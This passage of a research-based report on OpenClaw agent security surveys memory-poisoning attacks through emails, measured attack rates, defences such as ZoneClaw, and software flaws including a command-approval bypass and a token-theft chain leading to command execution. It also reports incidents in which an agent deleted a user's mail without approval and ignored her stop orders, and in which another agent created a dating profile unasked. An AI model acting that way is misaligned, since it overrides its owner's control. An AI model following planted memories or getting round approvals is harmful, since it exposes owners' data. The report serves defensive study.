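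3. The agent saves those facts and also saves the rule about blind copies. It has not yet sent anything to the outsider.
4. The session ends, and a new one starts without any of the earlier conversation.
5. OpenClaw loads the memory files into the new context window, where the rule appears beside the owner's real preferences.
6. The owner asks the agent to email a colleague a status update. The agent sends it and adds the outsider as a blind copy.

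Deleting the original email after step 3 would not help, because the agent now has its own copy of the rule. The owner also has little reason to suspect anything, because the colleague usually still receives the correct update. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the colleague received it in 29 of 30 trials, and the outsider received a copy in 21.

The same method can change where an agent looks for information. In another scenario, a forum post claimed that a software project had moved its documentation to a new site, which the attacker controlled. When the user later asked a technical question, the agent gave the attacker's answer in all 30 trials with Sonnet 4.6.

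Ma and colleagues blame the lack of source labels in the memory files. OpenClaw gives a line from a stranger's email the same standing as one the owner dictated. To test how strongly such lines influence an agent, they put a harmless writing convention into its memory, asking for a short section on risks and assumptions in suitable documents. The agent, using GPT-5.5, added the section in 14 of 30 tasks, although no user had asked for it. It never did so when the user's request ruled it out, and it did so in 4 tasks when a competing rule in memory discouraged additions. A remembered line is therefore closer to a default than to a command, but it can still affect the agent's work if the owner does not know there is anything to override.

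### Writing a false memory and acting on it

A false memory causes harm only if the agent saves it and later acts on it. The write rate is the share of attempts in which the agent saves the false memory. Here, the harm rate is the share of tests in which an agent that already has the false memory in its files takes the harmful action.

An agent can save a false rule much more often than it follows it. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the model Qwen3.7-Plus always saved a false rule that project updates should also go to an extra chat channel, but it followed the rule in only 10 of 30 trials. A defence that stops agents from saving false memories would therefore solve a different part of the problem from one that stops agents from using them.

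Wang and colleagues measured both rates on a live OpenClaw installation connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe in test mode, and local files. They tested for twelve harmful outcomes, such as leaking a passport scan or cancelling subscriptions, and ran 88 test cases five times with each of four models. The baseline column gives the share of harmful requests that the agent carried out without poisoning. For the harm rates, the team planted the false entry beforehand.

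| Model | Baseline | Memory: write rate | Memory: harm rate | Identity: write rate | Identity: harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 100% | 98.3% | 89.2% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 98.3% | 100% | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 100% | 85.0% | 96.2% | 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 65.4% | 60.8% |

The harm rates in this table are more useful than the write rates. The team planted the false entries by asking for them in Telegram chat prompts, so the write rates mostly show that an agent will update its notes when someone with permission to command it asks. That threat is realistic if an attacker has taken over the owner's account or an untrustworthy colleague shares the agent. The write rates show much less about what strangers who can only send email could do.

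For skills, the write rate was 100% by definition, because installing the skill put the attack in place. Opus 4.6 followed harmful written instructions in a skill only 3.3% of the time, compared with 75% for Sonnet 4.5. But that caution didn't help when the harmful part was inside a script, which Opus 4.6 ran every time, generally without reading it first. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the script and refused, which lowered its rate to 77.1%.

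### Comparing platforms

In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) object to tests that plant false memories through the user's own chat. When they tested whether attacks could get hostile content written into the agent's files, the hostile text came only from outside material such as emails, web pages and documents. They used a model to generate attacks and the simulated websites and files each attack needed, then selected 330 cases. Of these, 150 started with clean files and measured whether hostile content was written into them, 150 started with poisoned files and measured harm, and 30 tested ordinary prompt injection within one session.

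The team ran the persistent-state tests on seven platforms, using DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wherever the platform supported them. Nanobot is a general-purpose platform similar to OpenClaw, while SeClaw and ZeroClaw focus more on security. The last column shows how often the agent finished the owner's legitimate task, first in the write tests and then in the harm tests.

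| Platform | Models tested | Write rate | Harm rate | Owner's task finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 4 | 65.7% | 69.2% | 78.5%, 72.9% |
| Nanobot | 4 | 64.2% | 73.5% | 80.2%, 75.7% |
| NemoClaw | 3 | 56.2% | 50.9% | 74.0%, 53.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 4 | 26.3% | 35.8% | 72.2%, 61.0% |
| SeClaw | 4 | 13.0% | 10.5% | 52.8%, 50.2% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 only | 65.0% | 65.0% | 61.7%, 81.7% |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 only | 26.7% | 21.7% | 56.7%, 50.0% |

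These percentages do not estimate how often such attacks succeed in everyday use. Li and colleagues kept a generated case only if the attack worked in a trial run on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Before this selection, about 20% of the write attacks and 46% of the harm attacks had worked. The selection also makes OpenClaw and DeepSeek look somewhat worse than they would on cases chosen another way. The write and harm tests used different cases, so multiplying the two rates would not give the chance of a complete attack.

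The comparison still shows that the platform matters as well as the model. Li and colleagues tested Claude Code only on its working rules and skills. Both platforms ran Sonnet 4.5 on the corresponding harm tests, but the average harm rate was 80% for OpenClaw and about 22% for Claude Code. OpenClaw also finished the owner's task in 85% of those tests, compared with 50% for Claude Code, so some of Claude Code's apparent safety may come from getting less done.

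SeClaw has the same drawback. It has the lowest attack rates but nearly the lowest completion rates. It also comes from SaFo Lab, which published AutoRedClaw, so an independent test would be useful.

NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, did only moderately better than OpenClaw. With the three models that both platforms ran, the write rate was 69% on OpenClaw and 56% on NemoClaw, and the harm rate was 68% on OpenClaw and 51% on NemoClaw. A sandbox can keep an agent away from the owner's other files, but an agent that is supposed to learn still has to write to its own memory.

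Models also differed in which half of the attack they resisted better. On OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 had a write rate of 64.7% and a harm rate of 44.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower write rate, 54.7%, but a higher harm rate, 72.0%. An operator who chose between them on write rate alone would pick the model more likely to act on a false entry already in its files.

The results also depended on which file was targeted. Across the three models other than DeepSeek, OpenClaw agents were most easily led to change `SOUL.md`, with a write rate of 71%, while false entries in `AGENTS.md` caused harm most often, at 78%. Li and colleagues suggest that models treat the character file, `SOUL.md`, as less sensitive and give more authority to the working rules in `AGENTS.md`. A platform could reasonably protect both files more strictly than the agent's everyday notes, since neither should need to change often.

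### What the owner can see

An owner who noticed the agent saving a false memory could undo it, but chat apps usually show only the agent's replies. OpenClaw hides tool calls and intermediate reasoning from the conversation by default, and few people are likely to regularly check the memory files for changes.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested whether an attacker could exploit this. In each of 108 cases, they put one hostile email among ordinary ones on a real mail server, and the agent read it through a normal email skill. An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the false memory, did not reveal the change in its visible reply, and behaved differently in a later session. The false memories included facts and preferences, and the possible consequences ranged from financial loss to health risks.

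The attacker could send only one email and received no feedback. On 56 cases held back for testing, emails written by a specially trained model achieved all three aims 87.5% of the time on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. The rate was 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Sonnet 4.6. The attacks also worked on NanoClaw and Hermes Agent, and on a memory system that uses a database instead of text files.

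The 87.5% figure for OpenClaw is mainly evidence about the first two aims, saving the memory and hiding the change. Zhang and colleagues put each of 200 candidate false memories directly into the files of an OpenClaw agent using GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour as intended. GPT-5.4 was therefore already known to act on every false memory in the final set. The result shows that a stranger's email can often plant such a memory unnoticed, but an arbitrary false memory would be less likely to cause harm.

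Scheduled runs make it easier for a false memory to escape the owner's notice. If the agent checks the inbox every hour and notifies the owner only about urgent mail, it may save a false memory from an email without sending any reply. If the agent posted a notice in the chat whenever it changed a long-lived file, the owner would have a chance to object, although someone who receives twenty notices a day may stop reading them.

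### Asking before saving

Wang and colleagues tested a simple version of owner approval. They added an instruction to `AGENTS.md` telling the agent to propose any lasting change to its memory or identity files and wait for approval. The average write rate for attacks fell from 87% to 5%, but the rate for legitimate updates also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model.

The team concludes that this effectively stops the agent from learning. That seems too pessimistic, since the instruction told the agent to wait for approval, and an owner could presumably have approved many of the legitimate changes. The main drawback would be more interruptions, and some owners would approve false entries that looked routine. Unlike a lock on the files, the instruction also works only if the model obeys it.

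They also tested a security skill with a checklist for the agent to go through before any consequential action. With Sonnet 4.5, it reduced the success rate of complete attacks through false knowledge from 89.2% to 17.5%, and through false identity entries from 85.4% to 9.2%. Attacks through skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time, because harmful scripts could run without the model checking what they did. To get these results, the tester had to load the checklist at the start of every session. When the skill was only installed, the agent did not open it on its own, and attacks through false knowledge still succeeded 71.7% of the time.

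### Separating memory by source

ZoneClaw, the defence that Ma and colleagues built for OpenClaw, lets the agent keep a stranger's claim without treating it as a rule. It divides the agent's memory into three zones. The policy zone contains rules that the user wrote and no agent can edit. The trusted zone contains the facts and procedures that may guide actions. Claims from emails, websites and chats go into the untrusted zone, with a note of their source.

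Four agents with different powers share the work. The Observer reads outside material and records claims in the untrusted zone, but cannot send messages or take other outward actions. The Gatekeeper compares those claims with the policy and trusted zones and decides which to promote to trusted memory. The Planner and the Executor carry out the owner's requests without seeing the untrusted zone.

In the email example, the Observer would record the supposed IT notice. The Gatekeeper would find nothing in trusted memory to support a new blind-copy rule, so it would leave the notice where the Observer had recorded it. When the owner later asked for a status update, the Executor would send it without having received the rule.

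Ma and colleagues tested four attack scenarios, each with a user's request and with a scheduled run, on Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus. Without a defence, 372 of 480 complete attacks succeeded, compared with 6 with ZoneClaw. The agent still recorded false claims in untrusted memory in 119 of the 120 ZoneClaw trials with Sonnet 4.6, but the Gatekeeper never promoted one.

Checking each action separately was less reliable. A defence called ClawGuard, which compares tool calls with the limits of the current task, stopped every blind-copy attack with Sonnet 4.6. But it allowed 28 of 30 attacks that sent updates to an extra chat channel. Unlike an unfamiliar outside address, another channel in the same workplace looks normal unless something in trusted memory contradicts it.

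ZoneClaw's main drawback is delay. In the blind-copy scenario with Qwen3.7-Plus, a trial took 177 seconds on average instead of 78, because the four agents mostly work one after another. The estimated model cost rose from 1.9 to 3.2 US cents.

ZoneClaw's effect on usefulness is less certain. Agents with ZoneClaw completed the owner's task in 458 of the 480 attack trials. In one failure, the user had authorised a chat post, but the Planner did not pass that authorisation on and the Executor refused to post. On 30 ordinary office tasks with no attack, the average score fell from 50.6% to 47.0%. That drop could be due to chance, but 30 tasks are too few to rule out a real loss of about ten points.

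All six successful attacks were on Qwen3.7-Plus and used the false claim that a documentation site had moved. That scenario succeeded in 20% of its 30 trials with that model, compared with 1.25% of all 480 trials. Ma and colleagues also tried two attacks designed with knowledge of ZoneClaw, one with false evidence of approval and one that split the rule between two emails. Neither succeeded in 15 trials, but both were tested on Sonnet 4.6, where the ordinary attacks had also failed.

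Several other routes remain open. ZoneClaw's design depends on the user being trustworthy, so someone using the owner's account could plant false entries, as Wang and colleagues did. None of its tests involved a malicious skill. The prototype separates the four agents with instructions, tool restrictions and plugin checks rather than operating-system access controls, so a flaw in the platform could let one of them access files it should not.

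Plain false facts may be harder to stop than false rules. In a separate test, the Gatekeeper promoted harmless emailed facts, including a project's code name and a travel code, in all 30 trials. In the matching test, it refused the blind-copy rule in all 30 trials. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that it judges claims by what they would have the agent do. But a wrong travel code doesn't call for any unusual action, so the Gatekeeper might promote it as readily as the right one if trusted memory contains no earlier code to compare it with.

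## Which security problems are new, and which are familiar software flaws?

A false memory can redirect an agent even when the platform's code works as its developers intended. Other attacks depend on a mistake in the code, such as a missing password check, and stop working once the developers correct it and the operator installs the update. However, no update reliably stops a model from treating a stranger's email as trustworthy.

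Most published reports about OpenClaw concern coding mistakes. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, from IBM Research, describes many flaws in agents as "not fundamentally novel" because older systems have had the same kinds of weaknesses for years. Agents interact with many layers of a computer, so their developers have more places to repeat old mistakes.

### 470 security advisories

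Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 OpenClaw advisories, dated 31 January to 15 April 2026, by the component at fault. Their paper also gives an earlier count from February.

| Component | February (190 advisories) | Mid-April (470 advisories) |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Channels | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Command checks | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Code that carries out tool calls | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
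| Sandbox containers | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Plugins and skills | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| Context window | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
| Everything else | 0 | 6 (1.3%) |

Command checks had the most advisories in February but were third by April. The detailed analysis later in the paper still uses the February counts in several places. For example, it mentions 40 gateway advisories, 13 of them rated high severity. The full set has 121, including 47 rated high and 7 critical.

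The shares are a poor guide to risk because they depend on how many people were looking for flaws and where they looked. Advisories appeared at about 4 a day until 16 February, 12 or 13 a day for the rest of that month, and 5 a day after that. The mid-February increase probably came from more researchers examining OpenClaw's code, some of them with automated tools, rather than from a sudden decline in the code's quality. AISLE, a company that searches for flaws with an AI system, advertised itself as the largest source of OpenClaw disclosures.

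Many of the flaws would be familiar to web developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* lists six that the security company Endor Labs found and OpenClaw fixed in February. Three could make OpenClaw send a network request to an address it should not contact. Two were missing or faulty checks on whether incoming requests came from a telephone service, and one let a file path lead outside the permitted folder.

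Endor Labs says an agent platform also has to check values that come from the model. A programmer who wouldn't trust a web address typed by a stranger may trust one in a tool call, even though a stranger's email could have led the model to write it. Failing to check input is an old mistake, but the model gives attackers a new way to exploit it.

### Judging a command by its wording

An operator who turns on command approvals can restrict the agent to listed programs. OpenClaw interprets the command's text to check it against the list. The shell, the program that carries out typed commands, then interprets the same text by its own rules. If the two interpretations differ, OpenClaw can approve one command while the computer runs another.

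OpenClaw fixed three flaws of this kind between 22 and 24 February. In one, the shell joined text across a line break but the check did not, so a command that looked harmless could contain a second one that the check missed. OpenClaw now rejects any command with such a break.

Another flaw involved programs that contain many smaller tools. If the owner chose to always allow one of these tools, OpenClaw stored the approval for the whole program, so later commands could use that approval to do something different. The fix makes OpenClaw identify the specific tool before it stores an approval.

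The last of the three flaws arose because OpenClaw banned a dangerous option only under its full name, while many programs also accept shortened names. OpenClaw now works out the full name before checking. According to Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050124* (2026), a related flaw affected only operators who had added a certain sorting program to OpenClaw's list of safe programs.

Flaws in command checks matter mainly to cautious operators who turn approvals on. When approvals are off, as they are by default, an attacker has no check to get around. The 77 advisories on these flaws are therefore a poor measure of the risk of running OpenClaw with its default settings.

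Suwansathit and colleagues suggest running approved programs directly, without a shell. This would prevent the shell from interpreting the command a second time, but the agent could no longer combine several programs in one command. It also wouldn't prevent harmful uses of a permitted program. If the agent may run a mail program, for example, the check can't determine whether a particular message should be sent.

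Other platforms have had approval problems too. In October 2025, a month before OpenClaw first appeared, the security company Trail of Bits reported that it had bypassed human approval of commands in three agent platforms. The company's *2025 Year in Review* lists this work.

Lists of forbidden inputs have repeatedly caused problems in OpenClaw. The Hacker News' *Researcher Details WhatsApp-to-Host Attack Chain Using Three OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) describes two high-severity flaws in the filter for the environment in which host commands run, both caused by an incomplete list. OpenClaw fixed them in version 2026.6.6, along with a flaw in its rules on which of the computer's folders a sandbox may share.

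The sandbox rules blocked sharing certain sensitive folders, such as the one holding a user's login keys, but allowed sharing the folder above it, which contains the same keys. Suwansathit and colleagues had described a February fix that checked for this problem. Either a later version lost that check or the fix covered fewer folders than their description suggests.

### How smaller flaws combined

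Suwansathit and colleagues also describe three flaws that an attacker could combine to run commands on the host:

1. An agent's tool call could include an address for the gateway, and OpenClaw did not check it. A deceived model could therefore direct the connection to an attacker's server.
2. OpenClaw sent the gateway's token as part of connecting to that server. The token is a secret string that gives whoever holds it an operator's access.
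3. With the token, the attacker could log in to the real gateway and add programs to a node's list of approved commands. OpenClaw accepted changes to this list through the same route as ordinary commands.

After that, the attacker's program could run without a prompt. OpenClaw's fixes restrict the address to the local gateway and any remote gateway the operator has configured, and they close the route for changing the approved list.

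Each component was written as if another had already done the necessary checks. The code that connected to the gateway treated every address in a tool call as safe. The code that changed approvals let anyone entitled to run commands also change the rules for running them. No single check covered the whole path from the model's output to the command.

The paper's conclusion calls the three flaws moderate, but its abstract says "Moderate- or High-severity". Endor Labs' list includes a request flaw in the gateway tool, rated high at 7.6 out of 10, which is probably the flaw used in step 1. The combination was still worse than any single flaw, because a stolen token does not normally let an attacker rewrite the approval rules. On an installation without command approvals, the attacker could have skipped rewriting them.

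The paper also calls the complete attack "unauthenticated", which makes it sound easier than it was. The attacker needed no password, but had to deceive a model and then connect to the gateway. By default, other computers cannot reach the gateway, so a remote attacker who stole the token could not use it.

### Two attacks through the browser

A web browser on the owner's computer can provide that connection. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw in the web page that owners use to control the gateway. The page took the gateway's address from the link that opened it and connected without checking where the address led. If an owner followed a malicious link, the page sent the stored token to the attacker's server.

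The attacker's web page, running in the owner's browser, could then use the token to connect to the gateway, turn off safety controls and run commands. Restricting the gateway to local connections gave no protection, because the browser ran on the same computer. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, shortly before its public disclosure on 3 February.

A second browser flaw let a web page gain access to the gateway without a stolen token. According to The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026), the page could open a connection and guess the gateway's password any number of times, because OpenClaw did not limit attempts from the computer it ran on. Once a guess succeeded, OpenClaw registered the page as a trusted device without asking the owner. Oasis Security reported the flaw, and OpenClaw released a fix in less than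 a day.

Neither attack required deceiving a model. Both worked because the software assumed that any connection from the owner's computer came from the owner, but a web page open in the owner's browser can also make one. Developers of other local programs can make the same mistake, and the usual remedies work: checking which website opened the connection, limiting password guesses, and asking before trusting a new device.

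### When ordinary text becomes an instruction

Some familiar flaws become more serious when a model reads the affected text. One flaw let outsiders write to OpenClaw's log files if the gateway was open to the internet. In most programs this would be a minor problem, because only a technician reads the logs. An OpenClaw agent also reads them when it investigates a fault, so an attacker could leave instructions there. The security company Eye Security, quoted by The Hacker News, expected attacks to misdirect the agent's repairs or leak data rather than take over instantly. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13.

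Suwansathit and colleagues found four advisories with the same cause. Slack channel details, headers from an error-reporting service, link names and folder names all reached the model with nothing to stop it from treating them as instructions. A developer would have little reason to worry about a channel's description in a program that only displays it.

Messages between agents had a similar problem. OpenClaw stored them as if a user had typed them, because model providers require conversations to alternate between a user and the model. The fix kept this format but added a label to mark these messages. OpenClaw also leaves them out when it builds the agent's memory.

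These repairs work on text that should never give instructions. Protecting an agent from an email that its owner has asked it to act on is much harder. Suppose an owner tells a mail agent to deal with the morning's messages, and one of them, apparently from the owner's accountant, asks for last year's invoices. The agent has permission to read mail, open the invoice folder and send replies, because its ordinary work requires it. If the sender is an impostor, the agent gives away the invoices without breaking any rule.

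This attack doesn't rely on a software flaw in the usual sense. The owner started the run, every tool call was well formed, and the agent used only files the owner had shared with it. Suwansathit and colleagues call this kind of attack context manipulation. They find no equivalent in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and add it as a separate stage alongside five taken from that catalogue.

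Context manipulation is only partly new. Suwansathit and colleagues cite work on indirect prompt injection from 2023, well before OpenClaw existed. People fall for the same trick, and an employee who emails invoices to an impostor also uses only permitted operations. It is new for software to make this mistake, which it can do at any hour and for as many emails as a stranger sends.

Databases once had a comparable weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and a website might paste that text into its own command to the database. Programmers learned to send the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database treats the contents only as data. Language models have no equally reliable separation. If the platform labels an email as untrusted, the label is just more text for the model to interpret. Training can make a model follow such labels most of the time, but an attacker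 can keep rewording the email until one version works.

A strict rule against following instructions in emails would also make the agent much less useful. When a colleague emails to ask for a later meeting, the owner may well want the agent to arrange it. The agent has to judge which requests its owner would agree to, and it often can't tell from the wording, since a fraudulent request for invoices, for example, can be identical to a genuine one.

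Suwansathit and colleagues propose labelling every piece of text in the context window with its source, and having code check those labels before allowing a tool call. This could stop some attacks, but once a model has read the owner's request and ten emails, the code cannot reliably determine which of them led to a particular call. If the code treated the whole run as untrusted, a mail agent would be unable to send messages once it had read any.

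### Comparing an agent with an operating system

Niu and colleagues look for missing protections by comparing an agent platform with an ordinary computer. They liken the gateway to the operating system, the context window to a program's working memory, and the agent's memory files to the disk. They call this a "motivating analogy" and use it to identify five security principles that current agent platforms do not preserve.

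| Principle | On an ordinary computer | On agent platforms, according to Niu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | One program cannot read another's working memory | Skills, the user's request and opened files share a context window |
| Least privilege | Each program gets only the access it needs | Skills and plugins get all of the agent's privileges when they load |
| Persistent-state protection | The system controls who can change important files and can detect tampering | Memory, settings and logs lack these protections |
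| Cross-boundary mediation | The system checks what passes between areas with different levels of trust | Outgoing requests use the same credentials, whatever source prompted them |
| Separation of data and instructions | The system does not run data as a program | Text in a document has the same authority as the user's request |

Niu and colleagues think agents are at a stage like that of early personal computers, which gained powerful features before strong protections. The comparison works best for least privilege, the principle of giving each component only the access it needs. Language models don't require plugins to have the gateway's powers, and developers could run plugins in separate processes with less access. If Niu and colleagues are right, ordinary engineering could supply many of the missing protections.

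Process isolation is harder to apply to agents. An operating system can keep two programs apart because neither usually needs to read the other's memory. But an agent that summarises emails according to its owner's preferences has to process the emails and the preferences together. Developers can divide the work among agents with separate context windows, as ZoneClaw does, but some text still has to pass between them.

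Protecting files solves only part of the problem with memory. An integrity check can reveal that an outsider has altered a file, but in the memory attacks the agent made the change itself, with permission, so the check would find nothing wrong.

Mediation has a similar limit. Code can stop the agent from sending anything to an unfamiliar address, but it is much harder to write a rule for whether a particular contract should go to a familiar one. An operating system usually bases such decisions on who is asking, but on an agent platform the request always comes from the agent, whether it is following its owner's instructions or a stranger's email.

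Agents differ most clearly from conventional software in how they handle data and instructions. A processor can block code from running in memory marked as data, but a model must let an email affect its output to summarise it. Even perfect separation of data from instructions would not protect the model from false information, such as a wrong travel code.

Niu and colleagues' table of counterparts has no entry for the model itself. A processor would be an imperfect counterpart because it carries out a given instruction the same way every time, while a model that refuses a malicious request today may accept a reworded version tomorrow.

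### What counts as a flaw?

OpenClaw's security rules say it does not act on reports of prompt injection alone, so advisory counts don't measure how common prompt injection is. Only 2.3% of the advisories concern the context window, but that figure is consistent with prompt injection being rare or happening every day.

The rule has a practical basis, since an advisory normally lists the version that fixes a problem, and no version of OpenClaw stops its model from being deceived. But operators who judge their risk by the advisory list will learn little about attacks that need no coding mistake.

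The rule is part of a larger dispute about security reports. In the post on how OpenClaw became safer, Steinberger writes that the project received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or about 12 a day. OpenClaw published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. The other 28 were presumably still open. The 470 advisories in the study must be mostly or entirely published ones, so we can learn little from them about the reports that OpenClaw rejected.

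Steinberger complains that researchers gain more from an alarming report than from a fix. He cites reports that only describe what the software is meant to do, such as "plugins execute code", or that assume the attacker already has the gateway's token. He also points to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its developers ended their reward programme for security reports in January after receiving many reports that sounded technical but described nothing an attacker could exploit.

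According to Steinberger, the reports with the most alarming ratings were the least reliable. OpenClaw closed 95 of the 109 reports rated critical (87%) and, judging by its figures, about 54% of the rest. The real gap may be smaller, because any valid report whose rating the maintainers lowered before publishing it would no longer count as critical.

His post also acknowledges many real flaws, including faulty logins, sandbox escapes and mistakes in command approvals. It doesn't break down the 746 reports that OpenClaw closed under its own rules, so outsiders cannot tell how many were nonsense and how many described behaviour that OpenClaw considers acceptable.

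Some of those rules concern choices that an owner could reasonably dislike. For example, agents can access each other's conversations by default. OpenClaw does not treat this as a flaw, but an owner who uses a separate agent for strangers' mail may consider it a serious weakness.

People also disagree about how serious an accepted flaw is. Chinmohan Nayak, who found the three flaws that OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.6.6, told The Hacker News that an attacker could use them to run code on the host by sending a WhatsApp message. OpenClaw's maintainers wrote that the practical effect depended on the operator's settings and on whether untrusted text could reach the affected code. Both can be right, because an agent that answers anyone on WhatsApp is much more exposed than one that answers only its owner and has no tool for running commands.

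The number of accepted flaws depends on which catalogue is used. In June, Niu and colleagues put the number of OpenClaw flaws disclosed in 2026 at more than 130, based on CVE records, the standard public numbering system for software flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues had already found 470 advisories by mid-April. Not every advisory has a CVE number, so the lower figure in June does not mean that OpenClaw had become safer.

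### The Trail of Bits audit

An audit by one team avoids some of these counting problems, because the same people search the code and check the findings. In September 2026, OpenClaw announced the results of an audit by Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of that announcement, reports 24 confirmed flaws, of which 2 were rated high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. OpenClaw repaired "all actionable issues" in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33, which leaves open whether it considered all 24 actionable.

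Several flaws arose because OpenClaw failed to carry a person's permissions through every step of a request. This is an old kind of mistake, but agent platforms give developers many chances to make it. A single request may pass through a sub-agent, a shared session and a paired laptop, and each has to apply that person's permissions correctly.

Other flaws arose because OpenClaw used several internal names for the same thing, so a rule might apply under one name but not another. The display-name flaw was nearly the opposite, because it let two people pass under the same name.

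The auditors also found cases where OpenClaw checked one thing and then used another. GCVE (2026), a public database of software flaws, records an earlier example. In versions before 2026.3.31, OpenClaw checked a file's location and then read the file in a separate step. An attacker who exploited the gap between the two steps could read files outside the sandbox.

One lesson from the audit was that when an operator removes someone's access, the change should apply immediately, even to work in progress. According to OpenClaw's documentation, sub-agents that are already running are still an exception.

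The audit was part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that looks for flaws in open-source software. The auditors used AI models to search the code. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) warns that such models produce many "plausible-sounding false positives" along with real flaws. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers therefore review the findings before maintainers receive them. This review addresses Steinberger's complaint about worthless reports more directly than stricter rules could.

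The audit was only partly independent. Trail of Bits is a separate company, but OpenAI supports OpenClaw and employs Steinberger, and OpenClaw published the account of the results. The 24 flaws are very likely real, since a project gains nothing by inventing them. The absence of critical flaws is less certain, because an audit can miss flaws that its methods aren't suited to finding. None of the recurring causes in ClawBeat's summary involves a model that follows instructions in a hostile email while using only the permissions its owner gave it.

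## What has gone wrong in use, and how have organisations responded?

An agent can misuse its owner's permissions even when no attacker is involved. In February 2026, two people reported such cases, in which their OpenClaw agents had done things they had not asked for.

### The deleted emails

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. She asked an OpenClaw agent on her Mac mini to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, it started deleting mail anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

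Her screenshots show four messages sent between 6:00 and 6:03 pm. She asked the agent what it was doing, then told it three times to stop. The agent went on running commands, with a note to itself to keep going until everything old was gone.

The screenshots are good evidence of the deletion and the failed attempts to stop it, but reports differ on how much Yue lost. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that the agents deleted her entire inbox. The AI-generated summary in *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's record of AI incidents, mentions hundreds of emails. The lower figure fits the screenshots better, because one command was meant to spare recent mail and anything on a "keep list". That command also moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue may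 have been able to recover them.

The cause is less certain. Yue blamed compaction, in which the platform replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary so that the rest fits in the context window. The same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and she thinks the summary left out her instruction to wait. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* presents this explanation as her belief.

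If Yue is right, the OECD's statement that the agent ignored her rule is misleading, because the rule was no longer in the model's context. A model better at following instructions would not have helped much, but a platform that preserved such instructions instead of summarising them might have.

Compaction also can't fully explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop, because those orders were new. Either they did not reach the model in time, or the model received them and carried on. By default, OpenClaw now shows a new message to the model before its next decision, but her installation may have worked differently in February.

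Afterwards the agent apologised and promised it would not happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Such a promise has no effect on later sessions unless the agent saves it.

### The dating profile

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, wanted to see what his new agent could do, so he told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, "and other platforms". The agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a site where agents look for dates on their owners' behalf, and began screening candidates. Luo told the news agency AFP, in an article The Star printed as *Hot bots* (2026), that he was looking for love but that the profile didn't show who he really was.

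The profile existed, and AFP quoted from it. The rest of the story depends on Luo's account of what he asked the agent to do. Nobody has shown why the agent chose a dating site, but an agent told to join other platforms could easily have found one that was getting attention on Moltbook at the time.

AFP also found a profile with photos of June Chong, a Malaysian model who had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) also attributes this profile to OpenClaw. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told AFP that a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account that used her photos. He noted that agents on the site could only swipe, match, message and tip. If he is right, this was ordinary impersonation by a person who also used an agent.

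Yue's and Luo's cases went wrong in different places:

| | Yue's inbox | Luo's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Clear: make suggestions, then wait | Open-ended: join "other platforms" |
| Model | Acted without approval, possibly because the instruction had left the context window | Interpreted the request broadly and apparently did not check with him |
| Permissions | Let the agent delete mail | Let the agent set up a profile in his name |
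| Means of stopping it | Messages from a phone did not work | Untested, because he found out afterwards |

Both owners relied on instructions to restrain an agent that could already do what they didn't want. Luo's instructions were vague, but even Yue's precise ones could not block an action.

Goldman reports that Yue admitted she had been overconfident. Her test on a small inbox was sensible, but it could not reveal a problem that appears only when the conversation gets too long.

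### Counting exposed gateways

Usually only the owner sees mistakes like these, so outsiders cannot count them. In early 2026, however, several security companies counted gateways that answer connections from the internet, which can be detected from outside.

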